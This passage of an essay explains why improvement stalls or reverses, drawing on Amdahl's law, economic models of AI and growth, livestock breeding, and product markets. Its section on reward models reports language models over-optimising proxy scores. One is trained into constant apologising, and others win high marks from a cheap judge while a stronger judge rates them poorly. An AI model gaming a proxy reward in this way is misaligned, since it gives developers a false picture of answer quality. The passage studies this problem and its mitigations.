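| None | 100 minutes | 1 |
| 10 times | 19 minutes | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 minutes | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.09 minutes | 9.9 times |
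| Unlimited | 10 minutes | 10 times |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, 90 of which are spent on one part. Making that part ten times as fast saves 81 minutes. A second tenfold improvement saves 8.1 minutes and a third saves 49 seconds, so the user notices each one less. After the second, halving the other ten minutes would save about six times as much time as the third.

The law applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories, which had a machine with 1,024 processors, objected that speed-up should be measured on problems that grow with the machine. A weather forecaster with a faster computer can use a finer grid instead of finishing the old forecast early. Suppose a machine with 1,000 processors spends a tenth of its time on steps that only one processor can do, and uses all 1,000 for the rest. A single processor would take about 900 times as long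 to do the same work (0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000).

Both calculations are correct. Amdahl's law applies when a user wants the same result sooner, and Gustafson's applies when a user wants a bigger result in the same time. The extra processor cores that chip makers added from 2005 therefore helped weather forecasters more than they helped people opening a spreadsheet.

### Inputs that need each other

Economists describe bottlenecks with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution production function:

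Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, P is physical input such as machines and manual work, and I is intelligence, which covers design, planning and calculation. The weight τ sets how much physical input matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 0.5 and the price of intelligence falls by 1 per cent relative to that of physical input, firms will raise their ratio of intelligence to physical input by about 0.5 per cent. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

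With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 2PI / (P + I)

Dividing the top and bottom of 2PI / (P + I) by I gives 2P / (P/I + 1). As intelligence (I) grows and P stays fixed, P/I shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2P. When P is 1, this is Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work is sped up (p = 0.5).

The table shows output for three elasticities, with equal weights and the physical input fixed at 1.

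| Intelligence | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

Output has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. With no physical input, intelligence could still produce something at an elasticity of 2, but nothing at 0.5. When the elasticity is 0.5 and intelligence has reached 100, doubling intelligence raises output by half a per cent, while doubling the physical input raises it by 98 per cent. A firm in that position has a strong reason to stop paying for more intelligence and buy machines instead.

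### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, applied this formula to the whole economy. They divide it into an intelligence sector, which contains work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which contains everything that needs someone or something on site, including surgery and classroom teaching. If the two are complements, and AI grows while machines and workers stay fixed, output levels off, which they call intelligence saturation. In a car factory, for example, smarter control software can reduce scrap and speed up the line, but only as far as the machinery allows.

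The conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, for which they had "no direct measurement". They used 0.6, from the middle of the range of estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose because much factory labour is physical.

Even among complements, the maximum gain from intelligence depends heavily on the exact elasticity, σ. If the two inputs start out equal, unlimited intelligence can multiply output by at most (1/τ)^(σ/(1 − σ)). Kording and Marinescu set τ at 0.2 for illustration and tried elasticities of 0.5, 0.6 and about 0.9. The maximum gain is fivefold at 0.5, about 11-fold at 0.6 and about 2 million-fold at 0.9. An economy with an elasticity of 0.9 would still have intelligence saturation, but the limit would be so distant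 that it would hardly affect anyone's decisions.

Kording and Marinescu's simulations mostly concern wages. With a fixed amount of AI, wages first rise as AI takes over more intelligence tasks, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI doubles every six months instead, wages rise and then level off. With the elasticity raised to 1.33 and AI doubling every two years, wages fall before AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks, then rise without limit.

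These simulations hold physical capital and the total number of workers fixed, which isolates the effect of AI but doesn't describe a real economy for long. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. Each addition to the physical input raises the ceiling on output, so saturation would limit growth to roughly the pace of the physical sector rather than end it.

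Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation is indirect. Computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power was growing many times faster than the economy. Trials of generative AI in particular jobs found productivity gains of 15 to 56 per cent, but broader studies found smaller gains. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that Danish chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their time. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed Americans in late 2024 and found savings of 5.4 per cent among users, or 1.4 per cent across all respondents. Among the top 3 per cent of earners in another study, those who earned more had slightly lower cognitive ability.

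These results are consistent with saturation, but slow adoption, the weaker models of 2024 and the role of luck in high salaries could also explain them. None of the studies tested the case the theory describes, in which intelligence increases greatly while equipment stays the same.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a draft with preliminary numbers, divides the economy into many tasks instead of two sectors. It treats every task as essential and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. The tasks done least well are "weak links" that hold back the whole economy, however good the others become.

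If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, this factor is 1/(1 − s), the limit in Amdahl's law. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at that elasticity infinitely productive software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity at cognitive tasks that make up a third of the economy. Output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75.

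The best evidence for a low elasticity is the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers, which fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were good substitutes for other inputs, the share should have risen as computing got cheaper, because firms would have bought so much more of it. This is better evidence than an elasticity borrowed from manufacturing, because it concerns machines that process information. But the share isn't a clean measure of the elasticity, because in Jones and Tonetti's own model it also rises when computers take over new tasks.

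They also estimated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. At least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. To get this figure, they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, and assumed their elasticity of 0.3. At 0.1, the loss would be at least 57 per cent. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but as in Amdahl's law, improving the same machines brings smaller and smaller gains, and large gains require automating the tasks that hold output back.

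Their forecasts depend on how fast automation proceeds. If it continues as it has in American business generally, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only about 2.5 per cent by 2075. More recent figures, in the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), show growth reaching 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040 in a faster case where machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have. In the March draft, the fast case leads to infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. That is impossible in a real economy, but the model allows it because it leaves out physical limits. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, infinite productivity at the other 95 per cent would raise output only about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3.

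### Removing a bottleneck

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei accepted that intelligence depends on other inputs but expected it to overcome many of the limits they impose. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much and how soon being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, very intelligent AI may have to wait for slow experiments, missing data or changes in the law. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and no amount of intelligence can overcome the laws of physics.

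Amodei thinks the other limits will loosen over time. AI might develop cell cultures that replace animal experiments, for example, or design the instruments that collect the missing data. He guesses that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. One of his reasons is the history of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists knew of it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. The delay suggests that insight was sometimes scarcer than equipment, though biologists also spent part of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR did.

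Amdahl's law makes it hard to speed up a single project tenfold. If waiting for cells, animals and patients takes 30 per cent of the time, instant thinking would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. Amodei gives an answer similar to Gustafson's. He thinks many major discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel, and biology could advance ten times as fast even if each project sped up much less. But ten times as many projects would need more laboratories, animals and patients, unless AI also found ways to learn more from each experiment. Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

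Bottlenecks also attract effort because removing them is so valuable. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for spreading new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern, when companies would aim their research at the tasks that limit output. He adds that AI may change the parameters that economists estimate from past data, and he suggests treating AI systems as an additional workforce that can grow much faster than the human one. He concedes that these changes are much easier to propose than to build into a model.

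The elasticity can also change. When a video call replaces a business flight, a task that once needed an aircraft needs only a computer. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could make more physical tasks virtual in this way, and that output could then grow much further.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, bases its argument mainly on robots. It predicts that robots will match typical human workers at general labour around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That goes too far, because energy or materials could become the next bottleneck, and the elasticity would then determine how much they slowed growth.

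Robots may take longer than that. The price of industrial robots fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, according to figures cited by Kording and Marinescu, but the decline has slowed considerably. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after an American military research agency held a race for them in 2005. A bottleneck can therefore last for decades even when it is obvious and the reward for removing it is large.

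### What would settle the disagreement

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines whether a huge number of highly able AI workers would be enough for very fast technological change. It responds to predictions that such a workforce would, within a year or two, invent molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. The paper argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but much less about how difficult these technologies are to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the tools they control, and estimating how long they would need to develop it.

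Epoch AI knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If he is right, the physical input could grow very quickly, and assuming a fixed stock, as Kording and Marinescu do, would predict the result poorly. But the design assumes plenty of robots, whose arrival the two sides dispute. Epoch AI defends such calculations by citing past successes, though it admits to choosing favourable ones. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But he showed only that space travel was possible, which is easier than estimating how long engineers would take.

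An experiment could measure the elasticity more directly by giving some laboratories far more AI than others while keeping their equipment the same. The increase would have to be large. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, 10 per cent more intelligence raises output by 4.8 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 4.9 per cent at an elasticity of 2, a difference too small for any realistic trial to detect. A tenfold increase raises output by 82 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 333 per cent at an elasticity of 2.

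Statistics from existing companies are a poor substitute so far. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used 27 observations to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour at AI companies, and got 2.58 under one set of assumptions and −0.10 under another.

Another test is how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 2 per cent of those tasks each year since 1950, and the computer industry about 4 per cent a year since 1987. A sustained rate well above 4 per cent across the economy, including physical work, would favour Coey and Bayesian Investor. If the rate stayed near 2 per cent while AI kept improving quickly, that would be strong evidence for weak links.

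## When more selection makes the product worse

A bottleneck can make further improvement to one part of a product useless, but selection can also make the product worse. A chicken bred to grow faster may be unable to walk properly, and a language model trained to earn higher scores may write worse answers. In such cases the best version comes partway through, and selecting further in the same way starts to undo the gains.

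Some of the harm occurs because traits share resources or genes. A cow uses her feed to make milk, maintain her body and carry a calf, so energy that goes into milk isn't available for the rest. A gene variant can also affect several traits, or lie so close to another variant that calves usually inherit both. Breeders describe the combined effect with a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If two traits have a correlation of −0.3 and selection raises the first by one genetic standard deviation, the second falls by 0.3 genetic standard deviations, although nobody selected on it. In a 1998 review that Hill cites, Wendy Rauw and colleagues warned that such side effects were a general problem in livestock bred for high production.

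Selection can also do harm because people often can't measure what they want. Instead they select on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. Selection favours anything that raises the proxy, including changes that do nothing for the goal or damage it. Over-optimisation means continuing to select on a proxy after further selection starts to harm the goal.

The two problems overlap. Milk yield is a proxy for a dairy farmer's profit, and it becomes a worse proxy when high-yielding cows fail to get pregnant.

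### Meat chickens

*Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) compared two kinds of broiler, or meat chicken. One came from a flock that researchers had kept without selection since 1957, and the other was the Ross 308, a commercial bird of 2001. Some birds of each kind ate feed typical of 1957 and others ate feed typical of 2001. Hill gives the weights of the males at 42 days:

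| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 birds | 0.59 kg | 0.64 kg |
| 2001 birds | 2.27 kg | 2.90 kg |

When each bird ate the feed of its own period, the modern one weighed almost five times as much as the old one. Hill attributes about 80 per cent of the increase to breeding. The exact share depends on the feed used in the comparison, because breeding also made the birds better able to use a richer diet. The newer feed added about 630 grams to the modern birds but only 50 grams to the old ones.

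By 42 days, 3.6 per cent of the modern birds had died, against 2.1 per cent of the 1957 birds, and by 56 days the losses were 6.8 against 4.0 per cent. But farmers want a chicken of a certain weight, and at the same weight a smaller share of the modern birds had died, because they reached it sooner. Even on the newer feed, the 1957 males needed 84 days to reach 1.9 kilograms, which the modern males passed before day 42.

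Chickens that survive to slaughter can still be lame. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) assessed the walking of 51,000 birds from 176 commercial flocks. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk, even though farms had policies for culling lame birds.

Leg health had been getting worse until breeders started selecting for it, according to Hill. He reports that the breeding company Aviagen compared its 2005 lines with flocks from the same lines that it had kept unselected since 1972. At 42 days, the modern birds weighed 2,595 grams and the old ones 1,216 grams. Yet 75 per cent of the modern birds had good leg health, compared with 68 per cent of the old ones, and mortality was about the same. Growth had more than doubled without lasting harm to the legs, at least by the company's own measure.

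Aviagen has since added more tests. Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), most of whom work for the company, write in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* that Aviagen refuses to breed from any bird with a leg defect. Since 1989, its staff have used a hand-held X-ray device to find abnormal bone growth that isn't visible from outside. The walking ability of Ross 308 birds improved steadily from 2016 to 2022. Canadian government records also show fewer leg problems over time, which is useful support because the other figures come from the company that sells the birds.

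Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, put the heritability of walking ability at 0.14 to 0.24. Walking ability has unfavourable but moderate genetic correlations with body weight and breast muscle, so breeders can improve all three together. It is still unresolved whether they can fully offset the strain of ever faster growth. In turkeys too, a one-unit genetic gain in body weight goes with an expected loss of 0.27 units of walking ability, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*.

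Breeders have had less success with the broilers' parents. These birds carry the genes for fast growth, but they have to live to adulthood and produce fertile eggs, so farmers restrict their feed, which raises its own welfare concerns. Neeteson and colleagues report very high genetic correlations between early and late growth, so selecting for chicks that grow fast and adults that don't would mean giving up a great deal of growth in the chicks. Crossing fast-growing males with slower-growing females solves part of the problem.

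### Milk and fertility

In 1964 researchers at the University of Minnesota stopped selecting one group of Holstein cows and kept breeding another for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line. In the selected line milk yield rose and fertility fell, as they did across the country. The average American Holstein gave 6,309 kilograms of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 in 2004, but the cows of 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive. Management can't be the main reason for these changes, because it was the same for both Minnesota lines.

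Hill reports that Holstein milk yields doubled over nearly 50 years, from about 6,000 to 12,000 kilograms, and that breeding caused about half of the increase. He cites estimates that fertility fell by around 1 per cent a year. One likely cause is a shortage of energy. The cows became leaner as yields rose, and a cow that loses weight after calving may not be fertile until she starts to regain it.

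Genes played a part too. Ma and colleagues compared the DNA of unselected and modern Holsteins and estimated that selection had changed about 40 per cent of the genome. They found 234 regions with strong signs of selection, 125 of which contained or lay near genes known to affect fertility. With so many regions, some would lie near fertility genes by chance. The stronger evidence is that variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower the pregnancy rate in those 125 regions than in the genome as a whole.

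Ma and colleagues think that many of the harmful variants spread by hitchhiking, in which calves inherit a harmful variant together with a useful one next to it. Breeders can eventually undo this, because each generation's reshuffling of genes sometimes separates neighbours. They have more difficulty when a single gene has opposite effects on two traits. The gene DGAT1 has the largest known effect on milk production, but its variants have hardly changed in frequency since the mid-1980s. The variant that raises fat yield lowers milk and protein yields, and farmers wanted all three.

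Selection had not made any variant universal in the breed, so Holsteins still carried variants for better fertility in 2004. Breeders could make those variants more common if they had a reason to select for them.

### Putting a price on each trait

Dairy breeders responded by changing what they selected for. The US Department of Agriculture ranks bulls by an index, which multiplies a bull's predicted effect on each trait in his daughters by the value of that trait in dollars and adds up the results. In *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, USDA (2026) gives the weights it has used since 1971. Grouped into broad classes, they changed as follows:

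| Share of the index (%) | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein | 100 | 74 | 55 | 35 | 39 |
| Pregnancy and conception | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Cow survival and time in the herd | 0 | 20 | 11 | 22 | 18 |
| Smaller size and lower feed use | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| Udders, legs, disease, calving and other traits | 0 | 6 | 24 | 26 | 12 |

Cow fertility had been falling for about four decades when it entered the index in August 2003, with a 7 per cent share (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*). Many breeders had favoured large cows, but researchers found that the extra feed cost more than the extra size was worth, and since 2000 the index has counted size against a bull.

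A bull can still rank higher on an index despite his daughters' lower fertility if their gains in other traits are worth more. In the 2025 version, an extra pound of fat is worth $5.01 and an extra percentage point of pregnancy rate is worth $6. If one bull's daughters produce 10 more pounds of fat than another's but have a pregnancy rate 2 points lower, and the bulls are otherwise equal, the first ranks higher by $50.10 − $12, or $38.10.

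USDA expects that ten years of selection on this index would raise milk by about 1,540 pounds per lactation and fat by 137 pounds. The share of inseminations that succeed would rise by about 2 percentage points, while the pregnancy rate, which is the share of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period, would fall by 0.2 points. In this forecast, yield rises quickly while fertility stays roughly the same, which did not happen between 1964 and 2004.

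Some later evidence points the same way. *Genomic Analysis, Progress and Future Perspectives in Dairy Cattle Selection*, a review, reports that choosing Holsteins by their DNA has sped up genetic improvement in most fertility traits as well as in production. The average American cow gave about 11,000 kilograms of milk in 2024, according to *Influence of herd and environmental factors and phenotypic trends*, though that figure covers all breeds and so isn't directly comparable with the Holstein figure for 2004. But *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes* calls low fertility a persistent problem in American Holsteins, and farmers often cull cows for the low milk production that follows from it.

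### Why two conflicting traits can both improve

If two traits had a genetic correlation of −1, every genetic gain in one would lower the other. With a weaker negative correlation, some animals have good variants for both traits, and breeders can choose those. Suppose a breeder knows every animal's genetic merit exactly, traits A and B vary equally, and selecting on A alone would raise A by 100 units. If r is the genetic correlation, the breeder could instead hold B steady and gain 100 × √(1 − r²) units in A, or weight the traits equally and gain 100 × √((1 + r)/2) units in each.

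| Genetic correlation | Change in B when selecting only on A | Gain in A with B held steady | Gain in each with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 71 |
| −0.3 | −30 | 95 | 59 |
| −0.6 | −60 | 80 | 45 |
| −0.9 | −90 | 44 | 22 |

*Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites an estimate of −0.18 for the genetic correlation between pregnancy rate and protein yield in American cattle. With that correlation, a breeder with perfect information could have kept fertility steady by giving up less than 2 per cent of the gain in protein. Ignoring fertility did much more harm in the long run. If selection raises protein yield by five genetic standard deviations over several decades, and the correlation stays the same, pregnancy rate falls by 0.9 of a genetic standard deviation.

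Breeders had imperfect information about fertility, which is unusually hard to judge. The same source gives the heritability of pregnancy rate as 0.04, while Hill puts the figure for milk yield at 0.35 or more. Breeders judge a bull by the average of his daughters. This average captures a share n/(n + (4 − h²)/h²) of the true differences between bulls, where n is the number of daughters and h² is the heritability. To capture half, a breeder needs about 10 daughters for milk and 99 for pregnancy rate. A national system for recording pregnancies made this practical, but breeders had no ranking based on those records until 2003.

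### Hens that share a cage

A breeder can measure each animal's output exactly and still select the wrong ones. Hens in shared cages compete for feed and peck one another, sometimes fatally. A bully might lay 300 eggs a year while her three cagemates lay 200 each, for a total of 900. Four peaceful hens in the next cage might lay 270 each, for a total of 1,080. A breeder who picks the best individual layer will choose the bully, and her daughters, who may inherit her aggression, will share cages with one another.

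In the 1990s William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, housed related hens together and kept or rejected each family according to the group's performance. Deaths fell and egg output rose. Muir didn't have to score the hens for aggression, because a group's performance already reflects the damage its members do to each other. The method depends on housing relatives together, so that the genes responsible for a good result are common in the group the breeder keeps.

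Farm practice can hide this kind of harm. Hill mentions that deaths among laying hens had been falling in German tests, but began to rise when the testers stopped blunting the birds' beaks. Blunted beaks do less damage, so the blunting probably helped keep the death rate low, along with the birds' calmer temperament.

### Selecting answers with a reward model

Developers of language models want answers that people judge to be good, but people can't read millions of answers during training. So developers collect a limited set of human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score serves as a proxy for human judgment. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

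In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how increasing selection affects the quality of a language model's answers. Human labels cost too much for the experiment, so the OpenAI researchers treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the large model. As they selected from more answers, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

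The effort put into selection is easier to describe by its result than by n itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and for best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the harm builds up. Multiplied out, this is αd − βd². The harm grows with the square of d, so it eventually overtakes the gain. The reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

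For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, which corresponds to n of about 147, and the formula gives these values:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The top of the curve is nearly flat. Ten answers bring 83 per cent of the possible gain, and going from 100 to 1,000 does little harm. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore stop early, which also avoids writing the extra answers.

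Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher true reward. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores, they found a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d), which also has a peak.

Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. The expected gain in true reward is then a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy, as in the breeder's equation, where that fraction is heritability. If noise makes up half the variation, a proxy gain of 2 points brings a true gain of 1 point, however strong the selection. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must give its highest scores to bad answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward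 Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to overvalue apologies. Training against it produced a language model that kept apologising, and the training run collapsed.

### What later studies changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for true quality.

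The true reward doesn't always peak and then fall, however. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under common assumptions the true reward under best-of-n selection changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case with no fall, in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting harder does no harm.

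The best stopping point also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model supplying the preferences. The highest true reward grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory gives a similar result and implies that the divergence at the best stopping point should grow in proportion to ln M. Stopping earlier wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while continuing past that point risks over-optimisation.

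More data therefore moves the peak, but slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40 per cent. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. For their smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues tested this relationship against real human judgements.

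### Whether a broader target lets improvement resume

Each peak described so far is specific to one selection target. Broilers selected only for growth developed worse legs, but when breeders added leg health to the target, both traits improved together. Dairy breeders likewise kept selecting but changed the index. Over-optimisation was a reason to stop selecting on milk alone, but they could still gain plenty by selecting for other combinations of traits.

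Selecting for more traits slows progress in each one. Ma and colleagues found that variants changed in frequency much more during the first 20 years of selection, when the national rankings covered only a few traits, than during the second 20. In the table of genetic correlations, equal weights on two unrelated traits give each only 71 per cent of the gain it could have had alone. But a breeder who wants both traits is still better off with 71 per cent of the gain in each than with the full gain in only one.

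Adding criteria has worked less well for language models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. A cheap language model judged whether each answer met them. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's marks for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's marks for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. The stronger judge's marks for the scientific model fell further, from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

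Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. This reduced the scientific model's fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4 respectively. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models also reduces the problem without removing it.

The difference is probably in how the added traits are measured. A cow's pregnancy is a physical fact, and the record of it comes from a different source than her milk yield. In Yang's experiment one judge scored every criterion, so a style that wrongly raised an answer's clarity score could also raise its accuracy score. Adding criteria doesn't help much if the same mistakes affect all of them. Breeders also have to correct their measures sometimes. The American index rewards heifers that calve young, and USDA had to exclude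 records that began with an abortion because they had made some heifers look as if they had calved early.

### When nobody can measure the missing trait

An index can only include what somebody records and values. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Lifetime Merit Indexes* says that adding a trait makes herds more profitable when the trait has both economic value and genetic variation. Animal welfare doesn't fit this rule easily, because USDA gives it no monetary value in the index, though it says welfare may be a goal of society. Selection protects a cow's welfare where welfare coincides with profit, as in resistance to udder infections, but otherwise may reduce it without affecting her ranking.

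Occasional measurement can be enough to find the peak. Khalaf and colleagues devised a method that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to choose the best n. The true scores can come from a slow or expensive process because the developer needs them only for the sample. Without any true scores, the developer cannot detect the peak, because the proxy score rises both before and after it. The developer can then only limit selection in advance, using a rule such as the one Aouad and colleagues derived, and cannot check whether the limit was right.

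Breeders have another safeguard in their unselected flocks and herds. The Minnesota researchers kept some cows unselected, so they did not need to know in 1964 which traits milk selection would damage. Comparing these cows with selected ones later showed a loss of fertility that the national rankings did not yet measure, and it could also have revealed problems that nobody had thought to put in an index. Such herds are expensive and fall further behind commercial animals every year. An old language model costs almost nothing to keep, so developers can ask people to compare its answers with those of its successors, including on qualities that no reward model scores.

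## When buyers have enough

A company that knows how to improve its product may choose not to, because the product is already good enough for its customers and they wouldn't pay for the improvement. It is hard to tell from a record of performance whether this has happened, since high costs or a law can hold performance down while buyers still want more, and competition can push it up after they have enough.

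### Better products at the same price

Adner and Levinthal (2001), in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, built a computer model of a market in which buyers differ in the minimum performance they require and in the most they would pay for a product that just meets it. A buyer won't take a product below her minimum at any price. A machinist who drills precision parts, for example, has no use for an imprecise drill press, even a free one.

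Above the minimum, buyers will pay more for better performance, but each extra unit is worth less to them than the last:

highest price = P₀ × (1 + x)^(α/(1 − α))

Here P₀ is what the buyer would pay for a barely adequate product, x is performance above her minimum, and α measures how much she cares about performance relative to price. In the runs that Adner and Levinthal describe, α is 0.2, which makes the exponent 0.25. A buyer with a P₀ of 4 then values the product as follows:

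| Performance above her minimum | Highest price she would pay | Value of the last unit of performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | – |
| 1 | 4.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 6.26 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 6.93 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 7.11 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 8.00 | 0.13 |

In the model, each extra unit of performance adds 0.2 to the cost of making the product. For this buyer, the eighth unit is just worth that cost and the ninth isn't, so her sufficiency threshold is eight units above her minimum. She would still take a better product at the same price. If each unit cost only 0.1, the threshold would rise to about 21 units, so it depends on production costs as well as her wants.

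Adner and Levinthal simulated 100 such buyers, with minimum requirements from 1 to 20, and two competing firms that started with identical products. In each of 100 rounds, a firm could raise performance by one unit, cut production costs by 5 per cent, divide its effort between the two, or do nothing. It chose the option it expected to be most profitable in the next round, assuming its rival would change nothing.

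In one run the product began with a performance of 2, too low for most buyers at any price, so the firms first improved performance and let the price rise. From round 12 they mainly cut costs, because many buyers now found the product adequate but too expensive. After round 33 they did both, and performance kept rising while the price stayed roughly level. If a product costs 4 to make, a 5 per cent saving is 0.2, which pays for one more unit of performance.

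The order depends on where a product starts. Satellite navigation already worked well when government agencies were paying thousands of dollars for it, so companies that wanted to sell it to the public worked on cutting the price to about $500.

By the end of the simulation, better performance attracted hardly any new buyers or extra money. The firms kept improving their products because buyers choose the better of two products at the same price. When Adner and Levinthal removed the rival, the remaining firm stopped all innovation in round 50, although buyers' preferences were the same. In this model, satisfied buyers end selection only if the seller has no competitor.

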